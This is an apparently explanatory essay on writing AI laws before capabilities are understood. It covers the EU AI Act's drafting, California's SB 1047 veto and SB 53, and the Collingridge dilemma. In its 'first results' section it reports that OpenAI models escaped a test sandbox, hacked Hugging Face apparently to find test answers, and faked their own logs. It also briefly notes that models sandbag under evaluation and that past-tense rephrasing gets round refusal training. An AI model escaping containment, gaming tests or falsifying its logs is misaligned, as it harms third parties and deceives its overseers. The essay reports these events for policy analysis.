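# Writing binding AI rules before the regulated capabilities have been characterized

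## Background on AI laws and uncharacterized capabilities

Legislators in the European Union and the United States have been writing binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s. The duties in the EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, began to apply in stages from 2025. California's legislature has passed two bills on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. The drafters of all three wrote duties for companies whose models changed from month to month, and they had patchy evidence about what those models could do.

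A *capability* is something an AI model can do, whether or not its developer intended it or knows about it. *Characterizing* a capability means measuring its extent, reliability and risks well enough to write a specific rule about it. Millions of people can be using a capability long before anyone has characterized it.

### Where a model's abilities come from

A conventional program follows instructions written by a programmer, but developers build modern AI models differently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains. Developers first gather huge amounts of text, images or other data. During training, the model makes predictions, such as the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections (its "weights") to improve later predictions. After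 billions or trillions of examples, the developers have a base model. They then refine it by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones, and build it into a product with features such as a chat window, web access and filters.

An AI model learns abilities such as translating Danish or spotting a software flaw because the patterns behind them help it do well in training. No one writes instructions for these abilities. The developer chooses the data and the training objective, and finds out afterwards which abilities the model has learned.

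The AI Act's term for a model with many uses is *general-purpose AI model*, or GPAI model. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, quote the legal definition: it shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. An upper tier, *GPAI models with systemic risk*, carries further duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. American drafters usually call the most advanced models *frontier models*. Both European and American drafters mostly use *training compute* to help decide which models fall into these categories. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can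 estimate it before training starts, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out.

A compute figure does not show which abilities a model has, so developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores, and hire "red teams" to attack the model and look for failures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tests miss a lot. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, models in some experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the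 more reliable versions, so a regulator reading only the scores would not have noticed the problem. The report calls this mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap".

A model's capabilities can also change after release, as developers continue to fine-tune it, connect it to new tools, and let it use more computing power on each answer. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from such techniques, so a description of a model's capabilities that was accurate at launch may be out of date by the time a legislator reads it.

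### What a legislator may not know

Drafters need to distinguish uncertainty about what an AI model can do from uncertainty about how people will use it and about which safeguards work, because learning about one doesn't settle the others.

Biological weapons are the standard example of uncertainty about what AI models can do. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons, even though the companies had the fullest access to the models and strong commercial reasons to want a clear answer. They released the models with additional safeguards.

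Lawmakers may also know what a technology can do but not how people will use it. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, software was already known to produce realistic pictures of people, but the Act's eight banned practices did not include making fake nude images of real people. "Nudification" apps then spread, and two years later the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ninth ban covering such images and child sexual abuse material. Legislators aimed the new rule at how people had used the technology. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) justify the change by the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems since the Act's adoption, and state that providers may continue developing the technical ability to generate and alter images.

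Developers commonly safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers later found that users could sometimes get around the refusal by putting the same request in the past tense. A statute that had named refusal training as the required protection would have locked in a measure with this weakness.

Developers also know more about their models than legislators do. They know what data they trained on, what problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. A legislator may therefore lack a fact that a company already has on file, or a fact that nobody has. A reporting duty can close only the first kind of gap. Both kinds tend to narrow over time, but the technology also becomes harder to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

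### How a rule becomes binding in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposed law. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each work out a position on it. Both must approve an identical text for it to become law. They usually agree on that text in *trilogues*, which *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes as informal three-way meetings that the EU treaties never mention. The negotiators work from a table with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise wording. Once they reach a provisional deal, Parliament and the Council vote on it. Members of Parliament may still propose amendments, but adopting one would reopen the negotiation, so the wording tends to be fixed well before the final vote.

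According to Del Monte, 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term passed at first reading, the earliest stage at which the European Parliament and the Council can agree. Those proposals took 17 months on average, compared with 39 months for those that needed a second reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The AI Act also passed at first reading but took about 38 months from proposal to signature, and ChatGPT was released roughly halfway through that period.

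EU laws often apply in stages after they are signed. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline, the last rules for "high-risk" systems (AI built into regulated products) will apply only in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission's proposal.

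The EU can legislate faster when it wants to. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But the Omnibus mostly postponed and simplified existing duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones.

### How a rule becomes binding in the US

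The United States has four main routes, and they differ in speed and in how well the result survives.

A bill becomes a federal *statute* when both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. There is no dependable average for how long this takes, but a bill that has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

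An *agency rule* comes from a body such as the Department of Commerce, under powers Congress has given it by statute. The agency normally has to go through *notice and comment*, which means publishing a proposed rule, taking public comments and answering them before the rule binds anyone. The comment period often lasts one or two months, and a contested rule can easily take more than a year. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can write more detailed rules than Congress, draw on deeper expertise and update the text more easily, but that opponents have more grounds for challenging an agency rule in court than a statute.

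An *executive order* is the quickest form of binding rule. The president signs it to direct federal agencies, using powers the president already holds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to define which AI models would fall under a reporting duty, and set a temporary definition until the department did so. The next president can undo an executive order just as quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

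*State law* is the fourth route, and it has seen much activity on frontier models. California's SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in under eight months of 2024, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly during that time. A state law applies to any developer that does business in the state, but Congress can override it with a federal law, which is called *preemption*.

### Conduct, information and goals

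Most AI rules prescribe conduct, require information or set a goal, and the drafter needs to know different things beforehand for each type.

The AI Act's bans are rules of conduct. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. To write such a ban well, a legislator has to know that the conduct is harmful in nearly every case the wording covers. If a rule instead requires a specific safeguard, the legislator has to know that the safeguard works. Mistakes matter because a company must obey the rule even after everyone has noticed that it forbids something harmless or requires something useless. But a company can tell fairly easily what it must do.

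Drafters need to know much less about a capability to require information about it than to regulate it directly. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on certain models, and its temporary test for general-purpose models was whether they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The drafters needed to know whom to ask and what to ask for, but not whether such models were dangerous. A developer can't report a capability it has never looked for, so a duty only to disclose is of little use when the developer doesn't know what its model can do either. A duty to run tests and report the results is more useful, provided that an informative test exists.

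A goal-based rule names the outcome and leaves the method to the company. The EU's new nudification ban takes this approach to image generators that were not built for nudification. If abusive images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent them. The recitals mention filtering, refusal training and usage restrictions as possible safeguards, and adequacy depends on the state of the art and demonstrable effect. The EU had to know which outcome it wanted to stop, but it could write the rule without knowing which safeguard works best. Providers must work that out, and regulators must then judge case by case whether a provider has done enough.

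This makes goals attractive when the harm is clear but the remedy is not. They are much less useful to a legislator who cannot yet name the harm. A single article can also mix the types. The same ban prohibits outright the sale of systems intended to produce such images, which is a rule of conduct.

### Legal certainty

*Legal certainty* is the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, treats it as a constitutional requirement, but notes that lawmakers structurally lack knowledge of the new technologies they regulate. Trial and error is the natural response to that lack of knowledge, but law doesn't usually work that way. Any easy way to correct a rule also means that the rule may change after a company has planned around it.

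The conflict remains even when a rule is precise. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model has the "high impact capabilities" of the Act's upper tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can check whether its model exceeds that threshold, but someone will have to revise the threshold as training methods improve. A phrase like "reasonable and adequate" can go unamended for decades, but nobody knows quite what it requires until a regulator or a court has applied it.

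The AI Act's high-risk rules show this difficulty in practice. Many of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, but it entered into force only six days before the deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money to meet a date that no longer applied. In its *AI Act* (2026) press release, the European Parliament gave the purpose of the postponement as "to prevent legal uncertainty". The concern was reasonable, because most of the technical standards that would have shown companies how to comply did not exist. By the summer of 2026, no remaining option would have given everyone certainty.

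### The drafter's tools

Drafters have a number of devices for writing a rule now and leaving part of it open.

- A *trigger* is the fact that brings a duty into force for a model or developer, such as a compute figure or a test result.
- A *delegated act* lets the European Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law, unless Parliament or Council objects; the nearest US counterpart is an agency rule made by notice and comment.
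- A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard which, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption that they comply with the law.
- A *code of practice* is a document that industry and others help to draft, and that GPAI providers may follow to show compliance until standards exist.
- A *regulatory sandbox* is a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision, ideally so that the authority learns something too.
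- A *sunrise clause* delays a law's application until a stated condition is met, such as the existence of standards or a staffed regulator.
- A *sunset clause* ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A *review clause* requires a report on how the law is working by a set date, but leaves the law in force whatever the report finds.

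## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have built habits and investments around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022) describes these as an information problem for early regulators and a control problem for late ones. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, and he did not think better forecasting would help much.

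*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as an example. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small, trusted community. A 1976 article in a computing journal counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 alone and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program, compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses remained when the network became commercial. The example fits Collingridge's control problem better than his information problem, because specialists had described the weaknesses long before anyone was forced to deal with them.

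A law, like a technology, can become hard to change. Companies hire staff to comply with it, regulators build procedures around it, and amending it takes another majority. A drafter therefore has to worry about locking in a bad rule as well as a bad technology.

De Andrade and colleagues, writing for a policy programme backed by Meta, object that the dilemma makes innovation look like a one-way process. They argue that developers keep making choices throughout a technology's life, so regulators have many chances to step in and can set provisional goals and revise them as they learn. This describes a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks fairly well, but it applies poorly once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

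The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, called the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

### Acting early

The main argument for acting early is that some harms cannot be undone. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote that state's first AI safety bill, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that in national security nobody waits for an attack before planning a response. Bommasani and colleagues add that evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. They also cite the Stern Review, a climate change study for the British government, which estimated that inaction would cost at least 5% of GDP a year in the long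 term, and possibly 20%, against about 1% for cutting emissions. With a gap that large, a legislator can justify acting without being sure that the worst will happen.

A legislator who does not know what a capability does can hardly know whether a given precaution will work. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change make AI seem better understood than it is, because physicists had well-tested theories of both, and no theory of that quality predicts what an AI model will learn. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts looking at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control disagree about whether societal-scale harm is decades or months away. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical".

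Supporters of early action can reply that some precautions are useful against many different dangers. Protecting a model's weights from theft makes sense whether the model turns out to be good at biology or at hacking. The California Report uses seat belts as its example of a safety rule that left a product's usefulness intact. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, and in one 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. However, legislators could look at a working seat belt before they required it. The example therefore supports early rules that require a known safeguard much more than it supports rules that require a developer to prevent a harm nobody has yet described.

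### Waiting for evidence

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) makes a careful case for waiting in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, using Uber and Airbnb as her main examples. She argues that when regulators cannot make informed predictions about a new product, they should sometimes wait until they know more or the technology is widely on sale. If a coming technology may be dangerous, the legislature can use a sunrise clause to announce the safety conditions in advance, which gives developers time to adjust. For products already on the market, she often prefers temporary rules that regulators try on a small scale and then evaluate. She explicitly rejects uncertainty as an excuse for putting off prompt action.

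In her examples, mistakes are easy to correct and contain. A city that misjudges home-sharing can change its rules the next year, and most of the damage stays in that city. An AI model released online is available almost everywhere at once, so small local trials reveal less and do less to limit the damage.

American advocates of restraint put more weight on the burdens of regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI because it fears overregulation will chill development. Critics said even SB 53, a much lighter law than SB 1047, could be unduly burdensome and inhibit innovation, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local in 2026 that they had no regrets. Khanna's reason was that the federal government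 should do the regulating, but Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law, so in practice his position has also meant waiting.

Waiting does not in itself produce evidence, especially when the companies that hold it would rather not share it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco. Robust studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and manufacturers privately confirmed the link while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. The US Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964, and the first federal rule, two years later, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. AI companies are not very open either. A 2024 index gave major developers average transparency scores of 31% for their risk mitigations and 15% for their models' effects after release.

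Supporters of waiting can answer that ordinary law still applies in the meantime. A court convicted the Morris worm's creator under an existing computer-crime statute, and businesses that cause harm can expect lawsuits. But courts usually act after the damage. In 1998, American tobacco companies agreed to pay the states an estimated $200 billion or more over the first 25 years. That settlement came more than forty years after the early studies of smoking, much too late for most of the smokers.

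### Starting with duties that produce evidence

A legislature can also begin by requiring companies to find out and disclose what their models do, and write rules of conduct later. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this approach, proposing that developers publish their safety practices and test results, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that reporting serious incidents be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They call it "trust but verify", meaning that developers understand their models best but someone independent should check their claims.

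The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues cite support disclosure more strongly than they support early rules of conduct. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed uncertainty, and the tobacco companies also had the relevant facts on file. A duty to disclose would have helped in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI companies need not share those industries' motives, and that disclosure is insufficient without independent verification.

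One objection to a reporting duty is that a report prevents nothing by itself. A subtler one is that the legislature has to list the reportable events before it knows what the important ones will look like. The reply is that mistakes in the list do comparatively little harm. If it is too long, companies file some useless paperwork, whereas an overly broad ban can keep a useful product off the market. This reply works only if the legislature writes a long list.

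### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California has tried to follow this third path after rejecting SB 1047, a bill that would have followed the first by regulating early. According to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut a model down. Before deploying a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance.

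In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it would have applied stringent standards even to basic functions. He wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

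In the message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Most of his criticism concerned which systems the bill covered. Only his demand for empirical evidence was about timing, and he applied it unevenly, because his own worry about small, dangerous models was a prediction and he named no such model.

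Newsom then asked a group of academics for what became the California Report. By its publication in June 2025, the evidence had changed a good deal. The California Report reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that OpenAI believed its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also noted that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance, which gave some support to Newsom's doubts about judging models by size. Nine months of waiting therefore produced useful information, though much of it came from documents that the companies had published voluntarily and could have stopped publishing.

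### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law leaves most of the substance to the companies. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides that a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, which mitigations it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its weights. The law does not prescribe a particular standard for these choices. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

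A large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

Any developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects certain whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

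Legislators had weakened SB 53 to meet industry objections before passing it. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that result in harm. ARI, an American advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

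### The first results

The early evidence about SB 53 is not encouraging. It comes mainly from a legislative hearing and from journalists, because the state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently looking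 for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own experiment.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to KQED, this is because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. But the law's text in the committee's analysis also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and it exempts only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, and outside investigators found that the AI agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer could at least argue that OpenAI had to report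 the incident.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and those didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries than the public knows. But the law failed its first big test as a way to bring serious incidents to light. The public learned about the attack from the victim and from OpenAI, which also set the limits of the outside investigation. The investigators could look at only 18 days and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

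This is a strong argument against the threshold California chose, but a weaker one against starting with evidence. Legislators made much of the reporting duty depend on death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the state would often learn of a danger only after it had caused the harm the law was meant to help prevent. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another company's systems would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and legislators could have drafted it without a theory of how AI agents behave.

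Mission Local quotes Wiener, who believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. It also quotes a former OpenAI employee, who thinks the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Mandatory audits might have exposed weak containment earlier, or they might have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff seem to have done.

The attack changed people's minds. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared in November, in *Governor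 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Most of these proposals still need legislation.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still defend SB 53 as a critical first step that can inform later policy, and they want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of them worked on the 2025 report behind the law. Their defence is reasonable if the next step comes quickly. A little over two years after Newsom's veto, California is considering several of the duties he rejected, with much better evidence that they are needed.

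### A worked sum

Some invented numbers help show when legislating early is worthwhile. Suppose a new capability has a 20% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, will do 100 units of damage in the coming year. The legislature can pass an ill-fitting rule now that would prevent 60% of the damage and cost 10 units a year. After a year, everyone will know whether the capability is dangerous.

The expected damage is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the rule prevents 60% of that, or 12. After subtracting the cost of 10, acting early gains 2 compared with doing nothing for a year.

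Now suppose the legislature cannot repeal the rule, which runs for three more years even if the capability proves harmless. The chance that it proves harmless is 80%, and the wasted cost would be 3 × 10 = 30, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 = 24. The gain of 2 becomes a loss of 22. If the possible damage is 300 instead of 100, the rule prevents 36 in expectation, and acting early yields a gain of 2 even with the lock-in.

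| Possible damage | Rule can be repealed after a year | Rule runs three more years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 − 10 = +2 | 12 − 10 − 24 = −22 |
| 300 | 36 − 10 = +26 | 36 − 10 − 24 = +2 |

With these numbers, whether to legislate now depends on the size of the harm and the ease of repeal. At a damage of 100, a repealable rule is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 17%, but a locked-in rule needs a chance above 44%. Lock-in also makes it attractive to start with a reporting duty, because if the duty costs 1 unit a year, the same lock-in wastes only 2.4 units. Such a duty prevents little damage directly, so it is worthwhile only if it helps the legislature write a better rule sooner.

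The result depends on the assumption that a legislature that waits can pass a good law as soon as it learns of the danger. If passing one takes three more years and the damage recurs each year, the early rule keeps preventing harm in the meantime. That adds 0.2 × 3 × (60 − 10) = 30 and turns the loss of 22 into a gain of 8. The sum also leaves out the possibility that a bad early rule makes a better one harder to pass or reassures people who ought to be worried, which would favor waiting. It treats deaths and compliance costs as interchangeable and does not account for who bears them.

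The 20% chance that the capability is dangerous is the least reliable number, because nobody has measured that chance for a capability that hasn't been characterized. If it is 15% instead, the original gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1.

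## When a new capability appears during drafting

A legislature may find, while drafting a law, that the text no longer fits the technology. This happened with the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a new chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Drafts from most stages are now public, so readers can work out what each would have required of OpenAI for a model like GPT-4, released in March 2023.

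### A proposal sorted by intended use

The Commission sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It proposed to ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and impose few or no requirements on the rest. The "provider", the company that put a high-risk system on the market under its own name, would have to meet the requirements. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of these provisions published soon after the December 2023 deal.

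OpenAI would have had very few duties for GPT-4 under this proposal. It would have had to make sure people using its chatbot knew they were talking to a machine. In a recital, the Commission also asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with providers "as appropriate". But a start-up that built GPT-4 into a tool for ranking job applicants would have had to meet all the high-risk duties, including those about training data it had never seen.

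General-purpose models already existed before the proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and write simple code, about ten months earlier. Until late 2021 only developers approved by OpenAI could use it, which may be why it drew little attention in Brussels. But anyone who had tried to fit GPT-3 into the Commission's categories would have found the problem that ChatGPT later made widely known.

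*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single model that makes medical diagnoses, writes stories and produces software. The first use is high-risk, the second isn't, and the third depends on what the software is for. If a drafter keeps the risk categories and classifies models by their maker's stated purpose, the maker can avoid all obligations by stating no purpose or by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. If the drafter classifies models by their possible uses instead, nearly every general model is high-risk, and the maker of a program that people mostly use to write emails has to do the same paperwork as the maker of a recruitment tool.

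In a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". This has some merit, because a hospital using GPT-4 knows its patients and procedures and OpenAI does not. However, the hospital cannot inspect GPT-4's training data or retrain the model if it turns out to be unsafe. Some dangers also involve no deployer to regulate, such as when someone uses the ordinary chatbot to get help with a weapon.

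### What the Council did before ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and other groups warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk is not a neutral source, since the institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and he helped shape the provisions he is writing about, but the next draft supports his account on this point.

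In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, circulated a partial redraft of the Act, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). (The Council gave its later notes on the Act the same title, so they can be distinguished only by date.) The Slovenian officials had seen the gap and proposed to write it into the law. Under their new Article 52a, a general-purpose system had no "intended purpose", and putting one on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the duties.

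OpenAI would therefore have had no obligations for GPT-4 itself, only a request in a recital to cooperate with its customers. Uuk calls this text the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but the only special treatment it provided was an exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change more plainly as the exclusion of all general-purpose systems from the Act.

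France took over the presidency in January 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), its May 2022 text deleted the Slovenian wording and brought general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" into scope. Their makers would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements. GPT-4 can easily be used to rank job applicants, so OpenAI would have been covered.

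The Czech presidency kept that idea but put off the details. Under the Council of the EU's note of 25 November 2022, certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had specified how in an *implementing act*, a detailed rule that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Council wanted a consultation and an impact assessment first, and stressed that member states would keep "the final say". OpenAI would have had no extra obligations for GPT-4 on the day the Act began to apply. It would have had to meet some requirements later, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that it could have avoided even those by forbidding high-risk uses.

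The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers in the Council adopted it unchanged on 6 December. It proposed some duties for the makers of general-purpose AI, but it regulated systems by their possible high-risk uses and had no rule for models whose abilities were themselves the concern.

### Parliament turns to the model itself

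The European Parliament was slower and was still drafting when ChatGPT arrived. In March 2023 the two members leading its work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The objection had merit, and Parliament dropped the idea.

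In its position of 14 June 2023 on the AI Act, the European Parliament wrote duties for *foundation models*. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term for models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI would have had to look for foreseeable risks from GPT-4 to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them with the help of independent experts, and document any that remained. Because GPT-4 generates content, OpenAI would also have had to disclose that the model's output came from AI, design the model so that it did not produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data.

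Parliament's version was the first to put binding duties on the maker of a model regardless of how anyone used it. A team at Stanford compared existing models with the requirements and found that most developers fell well short, especially in what they disclosed about training data and energy use. Parliament set no size threshold, so a small laboratory with a modest foundation model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

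### Companies and governments push back

*Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, documents the pressure on the negotiators. Between January and mid-October 2023, members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials reported 97 that year, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' four-column table, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the compromise wording.

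Meeting counts measure access rather than influence, so it helps to compare what the companies asked for with what they got. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and Google wanted the negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models. Both objected to disclosing copyrighted training data, and Microsoft, Google and Meta objected to reporting environmental impact. The December draft dropped the role for outside experts but kept the tier, a public summary of training data and a duty to track energy use. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the industry had largely succeeded in preventing requirements for foundation models, but it reached that conclusion before the final deal, which doesn't really support it.

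The group also found that Microsoft had written to governments about the new tier on 13 October, four days before the press reported it, and takes this as a sign of inside knowledge. Microsoft probably did have inside knowledge, but any of the 27 national delegations could have provided it, since the Council presidency had been consulting them about possible compromises since 4 October.

Some of the strongest opposition came from governments. France had hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded in May 2023, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Under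 their proposal, OpenAI would have had to publish a "model card" describing GPT-4's capabilities and limits and follow a code of conduct, at first with no penalty for breaking it.

A tier for the very largest models would have done little harm to a start-up of eighteen people, although supporters of the three governments could argue that a binding rule might have burdened young European companies for nothing, since nobody yet knew which duties made sense. The dispute also put the whole Act at risk, including its rules for recruitment software and medical devices, because European elections were due in June 2024.

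### Seven weeks of drafting

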